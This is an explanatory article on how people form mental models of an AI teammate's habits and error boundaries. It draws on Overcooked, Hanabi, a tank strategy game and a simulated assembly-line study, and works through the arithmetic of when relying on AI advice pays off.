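# How People Learn an AI Teammate's Quirks and Error Boundaries over Repeated Play

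## What does it mean to know a teammate's quirks and error boundary?

People who work repeatedly with the same artificial intelligence (AI) system form expectations about what it will do and where it will go wrong. Researchers who study human-AI teams examine how accurate these expectations become, how fast people form them and how people act on them. Much of this research uses cooperative games, because a researcher can hold the AI's behavior constant, replay every move and compare it with what the person expected. The rest uses decision tasks in which an AI gives advice and a person makes the final decision. In both settings, researchers usually call the AI system an *agent*.

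A small case comes from Cramped Room, a kitchen in a research version of the video game Overcooked, where a person and an agent cook soup together in a very tight space. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) noticed that after the agent picked up a finished soup, it went right and then down to deliver it. It kept to this route even when the person blocked it by standing in the top right corner, though it could have gone down first. People worked this out during play and stayed out of the corner. This was an informal observation, and Carroll and colleagues do not report how many players did this or how soon.

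The players had formed part of a *mental model* of the agent, the beliefs a person uses to predict how an agent will behave and when it will succeed or fail. The agent's habit of taking one route is a *quirk*, a regular behavior that the task does not require and that a partner would not expect. When the players left the delivery to the agent, they showed *reliance*, which means letting an agent's output or action stand. They also showed *compensation* when they cleared the corner, changing their own behavior to make up for a weakness they expected in the agent. Overriding an agent or taking over one of its subtasks is also compensation.

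A quirk is not always a fault. The agent's route is one keypress shorter than the alternative when the corner is empty, and it fails only when somebody is standing there. A player who knows the habit therefore also needs to know when it does harm.

### The error boundary and the person's version of it

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) call those conditions the agent's *error boundary*. They define it as a function f(x, h(x)), where x is an input, such as a patient's record or a position in a game, and h(x) is the agent's output. The function returns true where the output is correct for that input and false where it is not. This differs from the agent's decision boundary, which separates inputs that get one answer from those that get another. For a program that predicts which hospital patients will return within a month, the decision boundary separates the patients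 it predicts will return from the rest, while the error boundary separates the patients it gets right from those it gets wrong.

The person's model of the error boundary is m(x′), which also returns true or false. The prime indicates that x′ contains only the features the person can see. A richer version of m would return a probability instead of true or false, and could also use the agent's answer and stated confidence as inputs.

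Some error boundaries are easier to remember than others. *Parsimony* is how simply you can describe the cases where the AI fails. "Wrong for young patients with low blood pressure" is one condition with two parts, and adding "and for old patients with high blood pressure" doubles the description. *Stochasticity* is how much failures depend on chance rather than a strict rule. If the AI errs on 90% of young patients with low blood pressure, the rule is still useful but will sometimes mislead. "How do people learn where an AI fails?" varies both properties in experiments with a simulated assembly line.

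Even after long practice, m may still differ from f. Bansal and colleagues point to limited memory and the small number of cases anyone gets to see, which more practice or a notepad might help with. They also describe a mismatch in what the person and the program can observe, which practice does not fix. A doctor may know that a patient skips his pills, which the electronic record omits, while the program may use trends in test results that the doctor has not looked at. Failures that follow a strict rule in x, the features the program uses, can therefore look random in x′, the features the person sees. Suppose ten patients look identical to the doctor, and the program is wrong about seven of them for reasons that depend on those trends. Her best yes-or-no model marks the whole group "wrong", so it will keep misjudging three in ten such patients for as long as she uses it. In general, if a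 share q of the cases that look alike to a person are errors, the best such model is right about a share q or 1 − q of them, whichever is larger.

Researchers test a person's mental model of an agent in two main ways. In *action prediction*, the person says what the agent will do next, and the researcher scores the answer against what the agent does. In *failure forecasting*, the person says, before seeing the result, whether the agent will get a case right. Someone could do well on one test and badly on the other.

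Team scores are a poor substitute for either test because they mix *task learning* (getting better at the game) with *partner learning* (getting better at playing with a particular partner). They can also fail to show either kind of learning. In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2026) had people play 20 rounds of Cramped Room with a *fixed agent*, one whose behavior does not change during the study. Scores stayed flat, but McDonald and Gonzalez suspect that people were still learning and that the scores didn't show it because the agent could do most of the work alone.

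### Overcooked-AI

Carroll and colleagues built Overcooked-AI, the research version of Overcooked, in which two cooks move around a kitchen laid out as a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Each delivery earns the team 20 points. At every step, a player picks one of six actions: up, down, left, right, stay, or "interact", whose effect depends on what the player is facing. The instructions in *CooT* (2025) also state that two players cannot occupy the same location, a rule that causes most collisions and standoffs. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) gives 400 or 600 steps as common game lengths in earlier work, but uses games of 2,400 steps, which take four minutes.

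The five original layouts pose different problems.

| Layout | What makes it hard |
|---|---|
| Cramped Room | The space is so tight that players easily collide |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Each player is better placed for some jobs than for others |
| Coordination Ring | Players must get past each other between opposite corners |
| Forced Coordination | Neither player can serve a soup alone |
| Counter Circuit | Passing onions over the counter beats carrying them around it, which is not obvious |

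Players can see everything in the kitchen. *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that this makes the game good for studying partners, because any trouble in coordinating has to come from the partner's behavior and not from missing information about the state of the game.

### Hanabi

In the card game Hanabi, players hold their cards facing outward, so each sees their partner's hand but never their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colors; each color has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards. Together they try to build one stack per color, in order from 1 to 5.

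On each turn a player does one of three things:

- *Play a card.* If it is the next one its stack needs, it stays and scores a point. If not, the team loses the card and one of its three lives.
- *Discard a card.* This wins back one hint token. The team starts with eight and can never hold more.
- *Give a hint.* This costs one token. The player names a color or a rank and points out every card in the partner's hand that matches it.

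After playing or discarding, the player draws a new card. Completing a stack also returns a token. *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) counts at most 20 possible moves per turn, ten ways to play or discard and ten hints. The game ends when all the stacks are complete, when the team loses its third life, or when each player has had one more turn after the last card is drawn. A perfect score is 25. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) points out that the published rules give zero to a team that loses all its lives, but much of the earlier research credited such teams with the cards they had already played, so scores from different studies need to be compared with care.

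Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to fully identify all 25 cards it needs to play. Good players therefore read more into a hint than its literal content. If a partner identifies a single card only as red, the partner probably means that it can be played now. This is a *convention*, a shared way of acting or signaling that works only because both partners follow it. *Diverse Agents for Ad-Hoc Cooperation in Hanabi* (2019) describes another convention, discarding unidentified cards from oldest to newest.

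In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) estimated how much conventions help Hanabi players. They took games from an online community and computed, for every card played, the chance of failure given only the literal hints and the visible cards. The actual failure rate was 26 percentage points lower. This community writes down its conventions and teaches them to newcomers, but an AI agent comes with no such guide, so a human partner has to infer its conventions from its play.

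### Where an agent's quirks come from

*Rule-based agents* follow rules that a programmer wrote, often from knowledge of how people play. *Learned agents* get their behavior from training, which in these games is usually reinforcement learning. The program tries actions and adjusts its *policy*, its way of choosing an action in each situation, to earn more reward.

Rule-based agents have quirks too. SmartBot, a strong rule-based Hanabi player, works out what its own cards could be by assuming that its partner follows the same rules. With a different partner, this reasoning can rule out every possible value for a card. When Bard and colleagues paired SmartBot with learned agents, it crashed every time.

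Learned agents have a more systematic source of odd habits in *self-play*, where one policy controls all the players during training, so the agent plays only with copies of itself. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, illustrate the problem with a game of ten levers. Two players each pick a lever without talking, and they earn one point if they pick the same one. Strangers can only guess, so they earn 0.1 on average. A self-play agent settles on some lever, say the seventh, and earns a full point every time it plays with its copy. An agent from a second training run may settle on the third lever, and the two agents would then score nothing together.

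Self-play searches for the pair of policies that maximizes J(π₁, π₂), the expected reward when policy π₁ plays with π₂. Relabeling the levers for both players at once does not change J, so chance during training determines which one the agents choose. Suppose one lever gives a reward of only 0.9, while the other nine still give 1. Strangers should choose the 0.9 lever because it is the only one that stands out, and guessing among the other nine has an expected reward of only about 0.11. Successful self-play would never settle on that lever, because the others give a higher reward. Hu and colleagues' remedy, *Other-Play*, trains the agent with a partner whose labels have been shuffled at random, so that an arbitrary choice no longer earns a high expected reward.

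The same thing happens in real games. One of Bard and colleagues' Hanabi agents used a color hint to mean that its partner could probably discard the fourth card. Another, trained by the same method to a similar score, used the color to indicate which card to play. The ten agents they compared scored at least 20 with copies of themselves, but some scored close to zero with any of the others. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) describes how self-play agents differ in Overcooked's Counter Circuit. When holding an onion just below the right-hand pot and facing left, some prefer to continue left, and others turn to the pot above them. Other-Play does not remove every such habit. Siu, Peña and colleagues note in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* that some agents trained this way use a color hint to mean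 "discard your fifth card", which a human partner could learn only by watching for a long time.

The Cramped Room agent probably kept to its fixed route because its training experience was narrow. The route was the shorter one, so an arbitrary choice between equal options does not explain it. Carroll and colleagues observed that self-play agents became very specialized over training and coped badly with people, who put them in unfamiliar situations. The agent's training partner, a copy of itself, would have learned to keep the corner clear, so training would rarely have penalized the fixed route.

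### When to rely on an agent

Outside games, the standard setting is the *AI-advised decision*. *Beyond Accuracy* describes it as a cycle of four steps:

1. The environment supplies an input.
2. The agent recommends an action.
3. The person accepts the recommendation or overrides it.
4. The environment returns a reward that depends on the decision and its costs.

The last step is what allows learning, because it shows the person whether trust was justified in this case.

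Let p be the probability that the agent is right, G the gain if it is and L the loss if it is not. Let V be what the person can expect from acting alone, and c the cost of doing so in time or effort. Relying is the better choice when

pG − (1 − p)L > V − c.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, derive a special case in which the gain is 1, the loss is β, and a person working alone is right with probability a but loses λ points for the effort. The person should then accept when p is at least a − λ/(1 + β). If the work took no effort, this would mean accepting whenever the agent is at least as likely to be right as the person. Effort lowers the threshold, but by less as the penalty for a mistake grows. For a person who is never wrong and loses half a point for the effort, the threshold is 0.75 when the penalty is one point and 0.95 when it is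 nine.

The p in this rule is the agent's chance of being right on the case at hand, and replacing it with the agent's average accuracy can lose all the benefit of using the agent. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) uses payoffs that show this. Accepting a correct recommendation earns 4 cents, accepting a wrong one loses 16, and doing the work oneself earns nothing. The agent is right 80% of the time, so always accepting earns 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents on average, the same as never accepting. A person who knows only the 80% figure therefore gains nothing from the agent. Knowing the error boundary lets them accept only the correct recommendations and average 3.2 cents per case, and catching just half the errors still earns 1.6. This advantage depends on p being above the threshold in some cases and below it in others. If the agent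 were 99% reliable on every kind of input, knowing its error boundary would add nothing here, since one would accept every time.

The same point holds for accuracy. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) writes the accuracy of an advised person as

p_H p_AI + p_H (1 − p_AI)(1 − FAR) + (1 − p_H) p_AI HR,

where p_H and p_AI are the accuracies of person and AI on their own. HR is how often the person takes the advice when only the AI is right, and FAR how often they take it when only they themselves are right. Suppose the person is right 70% of the time and the AI 80%. Two people might both give way in about two-thirds of such disagreements. One does so at random and ends up 77% accurate, worse than the AI alone. The other takes 90% of the good advice and 30% of the bad, and reaches 87%. They trust the AI equally often, and the ten points between them come entirely from knowing when.

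Some systems display a confidence level, which a person can use as p if it is accurate. A partner in Overcooked or Hanabi doesn't display one, so p has to come from the person's own model, m(x′). In shared play, the person can also change the input, an option the reliance rule leaves out. The Cramped Room players did this when they stepped out of the corner rather than accept a blocked delivery or carry the soup themselves. Their move put the agent back in a situation it could handle.

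## How well can people predict what an agent will do next?

How well people can predict an agent depends heavily on what it does. In the most detailed experiment on this, people predicted an agent well when it acted as a sensible player would, but they did worse than guessing when it followed its own priorities. Nearly all the evidence so far, including this experiment, comes from people who watched an agent rather than playing on its team, and teammates may predict it better or worse.

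### Ways to probe a mental model

Nobody can observe a mental model directly, so researchers infer it from what a person says or does. Each method leaves something out.

| Method | What the person does | What the researcher doesn't learn |
|---|---|---|
| Action prediction | Names the agent's next action | Whether the person knows if that action will work |
| Failure forecasting | Says in advance whether the agent will get a case right | What the person expects the agent to do |
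| Inference from the person's moves | Acts near the agent or with it | Which belief the person holds, if several would lead to the same move |
| Thinking aloud | Describes how the agent works, or reasons out loud while watching it | What the person knows but can't put into words |
| Rating scales | Rates statements such as "I understand the agent" | Whether the person is right |

The assembly-line experiments in "How do people learn where an AI fails?" use failure forecasting, and the word-game survey in "Why do people read intentions into an agent's arbitrary moves?" relies on players' own reports.

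In Cramped Room, a player who knows the agent's delivery route can predict its next move. The player can predict a failed delivery only if they have also noticed that the agent keeps to the route when someone blocks it.

People's ratings of their own understanding are the easiest measure to collect and the easiest to misread, because people can be confident and wrong. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, give the example of a programmer who wrongly believes that a coding agent cannot read the files on a project's ignore list, and who may therefore unknowingly send confidential data to an outside company. A rating of "I understand the agent" would not expose this mistake, but asking what the agent will do with a listed file would. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*,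 similarly contrast their own prediction test with an earlier robot study that asked people a yes-or-no question about whether they understood the robot's objective.

Researchers have not settled on a standard method for drawing out people's mental models of AI systems. Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy (2026), in *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, reviewed 88 studies that tried to do this and found that the choice of method depended more on the type of system and the habits of each research community than on any theory of what a mental model is. Some studies evaluated how well people understood one particular system, while others collected lay theories about a whole class of systems. Only studies of a particular system are much use for learning about quirks, since a general opinion of AI won't help a player predict what a specific agent will do next.

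Sanchez and colleagues add that each method makes its own assumptions about what counts as a mental model, which makes results hard to compare. They also ask how researchers can track a mental model that changes as the person uses the system. A single test at the end of a session cannot show how fast the person learned.

### Why accuracy needs a baseline

Action prediction produces a percentage, and the percentage means little on its own. Suppose that at each step an agent either waits or moves, and that it waits 70% of the time. Somebody who has noticed only that it usually waits can say "wait" every time and be right in about 70% of cases. A person who scores 72% has therefore shown almost no further understanding, though 72% looks impressive next to the 50% expected from a coin toss. One way to correct for this is to compute

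(A − B) / (1 − B),

where A is the person's accuracy and B is the accuracy of the best simple strategy. Here this gives 0.02 / 0.30, or about 0.07 on a scale where 0 means no better than the simple strategy and 1 means perfect. Even those two points could be luck. Over 100 predictions, a person who always says "wait" would get 72 or more right over a third of the time.

People with the same score can also differ greatly in what they know about the agent. Suppose the agent waits on 70 of 100 steps and moves on the other 30. One person correctly predicts all 70 waits but only 2 of the moves, while another predicts 52 waits and 20 moves. Both score 72%, but only the second has much idea of when the agent will move. Averaging each person's accuracy on waits with their accuracy on moves gives 53% for the first and about 70% for the second. Always predicting "wait" would score 50% on this measure.

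When an agent acts partly by chance, even a perfect mental model will not predict every action. Suppose the agent waits 95% of the time when the pot is full and 45% of the time when it isn't, and the two situations are equally common. Someone who knows these figures can expect at most 75% of their predictions to be right, only five points more than if they always said "wait". Their knowledge is easier to see if they state probabilities. The researcher can then calculate the *Brier score*, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability of a wait and the outcome, counting a wait as 1 and a move as 0. Lower scores are better. The person who knows both figures gets about 0.15, against 0.21 for someone who says "70%" every time.

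To measure what people have learned about an agent, a researcher needs a baseline for how well they would have predicted its actions before they ever saw it. Anyone who knows the rules of Overcooked can predict that a cook holding a finished soup will head for the serving counter, whoever the cook is. The most useful test cases are ones where the agent departs from what someone new to the agent would expect.

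### Predicting a tank in a strategy game

An experiment from 2018 included several such cases. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues first reported it in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) and published a longer article in 2020. The agent, a set of small neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, is primitive by current standards, but the experiment is still informative about the people who tried to predict what it would do.

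The agent played a simple strategy game, controlling a tank in the middle of a map with four quadrants. Each quadrant had a friendly or hostile object, such as a fort, a city or another tank. At every decision point, the agent had to attack one of the four objects. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points when it or its friends took damage. After destroying an object, it moved to a new map with its remaining health.

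The 124 participants were recruited at Oregon State University. None was majoring in computer science or had taken an AI course, though 78% had played at least ten hours of real-time strategy games. After a 20-minute tutorial, they all worked through the same 14 decisions in the same order. Each time, they clicked on the object they expected the agent to attack, explained why, and then saw what it did. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

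Anderson and colleagues divided the participants into four groups, which differed in what they saw after each prediction:

- One group saw only the agent's action and its result.
- One also saw *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of the game that most affected the agent's estimates.
- One saw *reward bars* instead, which show how many points of each kind the agent expected from each possible attack.
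- One saw both the maps and the bars.

Accuracy depended heavily on the situation. Nearly everyone was right at the fifth decision, where the agent had only one enemy to attack. At four of the 14 decisions, at least three-quarters of the group without explanations predicted correctly, but at several others, no more than 25% of any group did. At two of these, the agent faced similar enemies and attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest.

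The agent also surprised people by leaving enemy tanks alone unless a tank was the only enemy on the map. This may be because none of the six kinds of reward used in its training concerned tanks. At the fourth decision, an enemy tank was threatening a friendly city, and 77% of participants wrongly predicted the agent's choice. Many expected it to attack the tank because the tank was weak or because it endangered the city. Low scores like this suggest that people held a definite but mistaken belief, since people guessing at random would have been right about a quarter of the time.

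An enemy tank appeared again at the seventh decision, and again no group scored above 25%. By then everyone had seen the agent pass over one tank and, at the third decision, attack another that was the only enemy, so the rule was not obvious from two examples. Anderson and colleagues found no evidence that any group improved over the 14 decisions. This is weak evidence against learning in general, because the decisions varied so much in difficulty that a modest improvement could have gone unnoticed. The two tank decisions are easier to compare, and they suggest that seeing a quirk once is not enough for most people to predict it the next time.

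Reward bars may have helped with this habit. About half of all participants were in groups that saw the bars, but those groups included 13 of the 19 people who got the fourth decision right. With so few correct answers, the difference could easily be chance. The groups with bars also did best at the seventh decision, but no better than guessing. The bars appeared only after each prediction, unlike the displays in "Can people be taught an agent's failures before they meet them?" that show an agent's next move.

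### Describing an agent and predicting it

After the last decision, Anderson and colleagues asked participants to describe how the agent worked. The researchers scored the answers mainly on four ideas: the agent acts consistently, tries to maximize its score, attacks enemies rather than friends, and prefers large, healthy targets. People who had seen both kinds of explanation gave significantly better descriptions than people who had seen none (p = 0.005).

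They did not predict better overall. At three decisions, the group with both explanations had the lowest accuracy and the group with none had the highest. At the sixth decision, one participant with both explanations reasoned that the agent "attacks enemies with more HP" (health points), an idea that earned credit in the description test, and picked the wrong target. Another participant, who had seen no explanations, correctly picked the enemy with the lowest health.

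Anderson and colleagues attribute much of this to overload. People with both explanations had far more to read, and they ran out of time on 17 occasions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. The scoring may also have contributed. The four main ideas were principles the designers wanted the agent to follow, and its neglect of tanks was not among them. A participant could therefore earn full marks for describing those principles without noticing that the agent neglected tanks.

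Experience with games or engineering was associated with better descriptions of the agent in the group without explanations and the group with only saliency maps, but it had little relation to prediction accuracy in any group. Someone who describes an agent well may therefore still predict its next move poorly.

The reasons people gave for their predictions help explain their successes and mistakes. At every decision, at least half of each group mentioned something about the current state of the game, such as an object's health. Some stated what they would do in the agent's place. One wrote, "I'll attack the enemy, not my ally". Predicting this way requires no knowledge of the agent and works as long as the agent's priorities match the player's own, but it fails on quirks.

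### People and algorithms on the same task

In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) let people watch each agent for longer before asking for predictions. The agents walked around a small grid world called Construction, where they could pick up colored blocks and put them down. An agent has six possible actions at each step, so random guessing would be right 17% of the time.

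Jha and colleagues wrote ten scripts for agents to follow. Some were simple patrols, such as moving left until reaching a wall and then right until reaching the opposite wall. Others had a goal, such as carrying a green block to a corner. One agent patrolled the four corners but kept leaving the edge of the grid to avoid colored blocks, because its program penalized touching them. The researchers also had ten people act out each script as they understood it, without seeing the code.

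Another 25 people watched 20 steps of play by these human players and then predicted the next five actions. The researchers used the same procedure in a separate study of the scripted agents. In both studies, the predictors first saw three other examples of the same agent or player, to get used to the grid and the kinds of behavior they might see.

The algorithms had to make predictions from the current example alone. Jha and colleagues' own method, called ROTE, prompts a language model to write up to 30 short programs that could explain the moves so far. It then weights each program λ by

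p(λ | h) ∝ p(λ) × ∏ p(aᵢ | oᵢ, λ),

where h is the history of moves, p(λ) is the program's initial probability, and aᵢ is the action taken in situation oᵢ. If the program would have chosen that action, the action gets a probability of 1 − ε. Otherwise, it gets an equal share of the small remainder ε. With six actions and an ε of, say, 0.1, these probabilities are 0.9 and 0.02, so each mismatch makes a program 45 times less likely relative to one that fits. A program with three more mismatches than its rival ends up about 91,000 times less likely, if they started out equal. This is why 20 steps can be enough to identify a routine, provided the right program is among the candidates.

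The researchers compared ROTE with asking a language model directly for the next action and with AutoToM, which infers an agent's beliefs and goals and uses them to predict its actions. They tried several language models and settings, and the table gives each method's best accuracy at predicting several steps ahead.

| Method | Scripted agents | Human players |
|---|---|---|
| ROTE | 52% | 33% |
| Language model asked directly | 34% | 18% |
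| AutoToM | 20% | 16% |
| Random guessing | 17% | 17% |

People's accuracy did not differ significantly from ROTE's on the scripted agents, either for the next step (p = 0.31) or for several steps (p = 0.17). Jha and colleagues also report that ROTE matched people at predicting human players. A nonsignificant difference in a study this small does not prove that people and ROTE are equally good. The comparison should also have favored people, because they had seen three extra examples and predicted five steps ahead, while the standard test for the algorithms ran to about ten. Since ROTE was wrong about nearly half the scripted agents' moves, people with similar accuracy were probably wrong about many of them too, even though every script was a fixed routine.

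People and ROTE also differed in which behaviors they predicted well, which the overall scores don't show. When predicting human players, ROTE did better than people on some repetitive routines, such as going up if possible and otherwise down. People were much better at predicting a clockwise patrol and tasks with a purpose, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. This fits the reasons participants gave in the tank experiment. People seem to predict well when they can work out what an agent is trying to achieve, and less well when a quirk serves no purpose.

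Random guessing is easy to beat on this task, because an agent that is walking along a wall will usually take another step in the same direction. Jha and colleagues checked whether ROTE merely benefited from repetition. Its accuracy had almost no correlation with how often an agent repeated actions (0.06) and a modest one with how often the agent revisited the same state (0.30). They did not include a baseline that always repeats the last action, which would show how much of people's accuracy came from noticing which way the agent was moving.

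### Inferring beliefs from movement

All these tests interrupt people with questions. Brooks and Szafir (2019), in *Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction*, tried to infer people's beliefs about an agent from how they moved around it. They recruited 102 people online to steer a character across a grid to a goal without colliding with a virtual robot. The robot behaved in one of four ways: it stood still, moved at random, headed for the person's starting point, or chased the person. Each participant completed five successful trials with each behavior.

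The method assumes that people favor moves that seem likely to pay off, given what they believe about the robot. If a person in state s believes in model m of the robot, the probability of move a is

p(a | s, m) = e^Q(s, m, a) / Z,

where Q is the total reward the person can expect after that move if the robot behaves as m predicts, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Multiplying these probabilities over all of a person's moves shows how well each model explains their path. Brooks and Szafir gave the four models equal probability at the start and chose whichever one explained the path best.

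They tuned the method on data from ten participants and tested it on the other 92. It identified the right model 45.2% of the time (25% by chance), and the right model was among its top two choices 78.5% of the time (50% by chance). Most errors came from confusing the stationary robot with the one heading for a fixed place, or the random robot with the chasing one. People could safely walk close to a robot that stood still or followed a known course, but had to keep more distance from a random or chasing one. Beliefs that lead to the same Q values predict the same moves, so no amount of movement data can separate them. A method that always told safe robots from unsafe ones and then guessed between the two candidates would score 50%, slightly more than this one did.

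Brooks and Szafir told participants what the robot would do, gave them a practice trial and made them correctly answer a question about its next move before the real trials began, so the study did not test how well people learn an agent's behavior. They did this because they needed to know each person's belief to check whether the method could recover it. They also excluded trials that ended in a collision, where participants were most likely to have misjudged the robot.

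In Overcooked, a player's movements can show that they have adapted to a partner's habit, but may not show what they believe about it. A player who stays out of the corner in Cramped Room may know the agent's delivery route, or may just be avoiding a partner who seems clumsy. To tell which, a researcher would need a situation where the two beliefs call for different moves.

### From watching to playing

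Participants in the tank and Construction experiments never affected the agent they were predicting. *Can you see how I learn?* (2025) also studied observers. It showed people six videos of simulated robots in training and examined what they inferred about how the robots learn. Observers and players face different conditions, and it isn't clear which group should form the better mental model.

Observers have more time than players and can give the agent their full attention. Participants in the tank experiment had eight minutes for most decisions, while a step in Overcooked can last a tenth of a second. A player also has to watch the pots and plan their own route.

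On the other hand, players can experiment. A player who suspects that the agent won't change its route can block it and see what happens. Players also tend to see many more of the agent's actions than the 14 decisions or 20 steps in these studies. But a player who has learned to keep out of the corner no longer sees how the agent reacts to being blocked there. The player's model of the agent may then be accurate for the situations they allow to happen but untested in others.

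No published Overcooked or Hanabi experiment seems to have paused the game to ask players for their partner's next action. Recent work on human pairs shows that brief interruptions are at least practical. In *Humans' ALMANAC* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), 25 pairs of people worked on the Map Task, in which one person guides another in drawing a route. The pairs stopped when the route was 25%, 50% and 75% complete and spent 10 to 20 seconds recording what they thought their partner intended. Afterward, each person reviewed their own actions and labeled what they had believed at the time, using the recordings to help them remember, which produced labels for 2,987 actions.

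Chen and colleagues' labels record people's beliefs without showing whether they were correct. In the larger part of the data, people judged that their partner had understood and was aligned with them at 66% of actions when the guide could watch the drawing, and at 49% when the guide could not. Results varied widely between pairs, so the gap may be partly chance. Even if it is real, the pairs with a shared view may only have felt that they understood each other better. With a fixed agent, a researcher could check a player's prediction by running the agent's policy from the same position.

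The best prediction question would depend on the game. In Overcooked, asking for the agent's next keypress would reveal little, because a cook crossing the kitchen often presses the same key several times in a row. Asking where the agent will take the onion it is holding would reveal more. In Hanabi, the agent chooses hints by looking at the player's cards, which the player cannot see, so even someone who knew the agent's policy perfectly could not always predict its next hint. Predicting the agent's plays and discards is a fairer test, because the player can see the agent's cards and knows every hint it has received. A wrong prediction is then more likely to reflect a gap in the player's model of the agent.

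## How do people learn where an AI fails?

People in these experiments mostly learn an AI's error boundary by suffering the consequences of its mistakes. They accept a wrong answer, notice something about the case and form a rule about when the AI fails, which they correct after later mistakes. They seem to learn the boundary better when failures follow a short, strict pattern than when failures are partly random. The size of that advantage is uncertain, because the best-known experiments may have changed other things along with the pattern.

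Those experiments appear in *Beyond Accuracy*, where Bansal and colleagues had online workers label objects on a simulated assembly line.

### The assembly line

Objects of various shapes, colors and sizes pass along the line, and the worker has to label each one as defective or not. An AI called Marvin recommends a label. The worker can accept it or press a "compute" button, which always gives the right answer. The true labels are random, so nobody can learn to recognize a defective object. The only useful thing to learn is which objects Marvin gets wrong, so the game almost entirely tests how well people learn about their partner.

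The payoffs match those in the earlier example of an agent that is right 80% of the time: 4 cents for accepting a correct label, a loss of 16 for accepting a wrong one, and nothing for computing. If Marvin is right with probability p, accepting earns an average of

4p − 16(1 − p) = 20p − 16 cents,

which is above zero only when p is greater than 0.8. Someone who thinks Marvin has a 70% chance of being right about blue squares should press compute, because accepting would lose 2 cents on average.

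Bansal and colleagues defined Marvin's failures with rules. A *literal* is one feature with one value, such as "red" or "small", and a *conjunction* joins literals with "and". "Red and square" is one conjunction with two literals, and "red and square, or small and circle" is two conjunctions with two literals each. Some features are easier to notice than others, so workers in the same condition got different rules with the same structure. For example, Marvin might fail on red squares for one worker and on blue circles for another. The researchers hired 25 workers per condition through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs.

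On average, workers' earnings moved closer over time to those of a player who knew the error boundary of Marvin, the AI, from the start. The gap was widest in the early rounds and when Marvin was wrong, because accepting a wrong label cost 16 cents, while overriding a correct one forfeited only 4.

### From "small red circles" to "small circles"

Bansal and colleagues trace one worker's decisions. Marvin, the AI, got every small circle wrong and everything else right, and she could see three features of each object. Early on, she accepted a wrong label for a small red circle and lost 16 cents. She then began to override Marvin on small red circles but kept accepting its labels for small blue ones, which cost her more money. She eventually learned to override it on small blue circles, but then accepted another wrong label for a small red one. After that, she overrode Marvin on small circles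 of both colors and made no more errors. Most of her wrong decisions came before round 45.

Her early model was *over-fitted*, meaning it missed cases inside the true error boundary. An *over-generalized* model includes cases that the AI gets right, as it would if a worker distrusted Marvin on everything small. A model can also have both faults, as "small red objects" does by wrongly including small red squares and leaving out small blue circles.

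The two faults have different costs. Suppose small circles make up 20% of the objects, half of them red and half blue, and small squares, large circles and large squares share the other 80% equally. A worker who knows the rule earns an average of 3.2 cents per object. One who overrides only on small red circles loses 16 cents on each small blue circle, a tenth of all objects, and averages 1.6 cents. One who overrides on everything small gives up 4 cents on each small square and averages about 2.1 cents.

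Over-generalizing costs less in this case, but it may take longer to correct. A worker with an over-fitted model keeps losing 16 cents at a time, which is easy to notice. A worker who over-generalizes overrides Marvin too often. Computing pays nothing whether or not Marvin was right, so this worker can discover the mistake only by comparing the computed label with Marvin's.

The worker in the example probably had enough evidence well before she settled on the right rule. If each feature has two values, an error on a small red circle is consistent with seven single-conjunction rules: "small", "red", "circle", the three pairs, and all three together. An error on a small blue circle rules out the four that include "red". A correct label for a small square then rules out "small", and a correct label for a large circle rules out "circle", leaving only "small circle".

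Four suitable rounds would therefore be enough. If 20% of objects were small circles, a player would need about 15 rounds on average to see both a red one and a blue one, and would usually see large circles and small squares in that time too. This worker took about three times as long. Her late mistake on a red circle suggests that she had trouble combining what she had learned about the two colors. However, a person who does not assume that the failures follow a single strict rule would reasonably want more evidence, and Bansal and colleagues do not report how many other workers took a similar path.

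### Simple rules, or a more accurate Marvin?

Workers earned more when Marvin's failures followed one conjunction than when they followed two. They generally earned less when the objects had more visible features. Extra features make learning harder even if they are unrelated to the failures, because they add possible rules. A conjunction can include either value of a two-valued feature or leave the feature out, so n features allow 3ⁿ − 1 conjunctions, which is 26 with three features, 80 with four and 242 with five. Bansal and colleagues advise developers to remove irrelevant features, and to weigh how much each remaining feature improves the AI's accuracy against how much harder it makes the AI to understand.

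For a given number of visible features, workers earned more when the rule had more literals. This doesn't fit the idea that simpler rules are easier, because adding a literal to a conjunction makes the rule longer, and so less parsimonious by Bansal and colleagues' own definition. They attribute the result to the errors, which "become more specific". But in *A Case for Backward Compatibility*, Bansal and colleagues summarize experiments on the same platform as showing that rules with fewer literals are easier to learn.

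A more specific error rule might have raised workers' earnings by making Marvin err less often, even if they learned the boundary no better. If every combination of two-valued features is equally common, a rule with two literals covers a quarter of the objects and a rule with three covers an eighth. Adding the third literal would raise Marvin's accuracy from 75% to 87.5%, and a perfect player's average earnings from 3 cents to 3.5 cents per object. The same problem could exaggerate the benefit of having one conjunction instead of two. "Red and square, or small and circle" covers half of all objects, so a perfect player would average only 2 cents per object.

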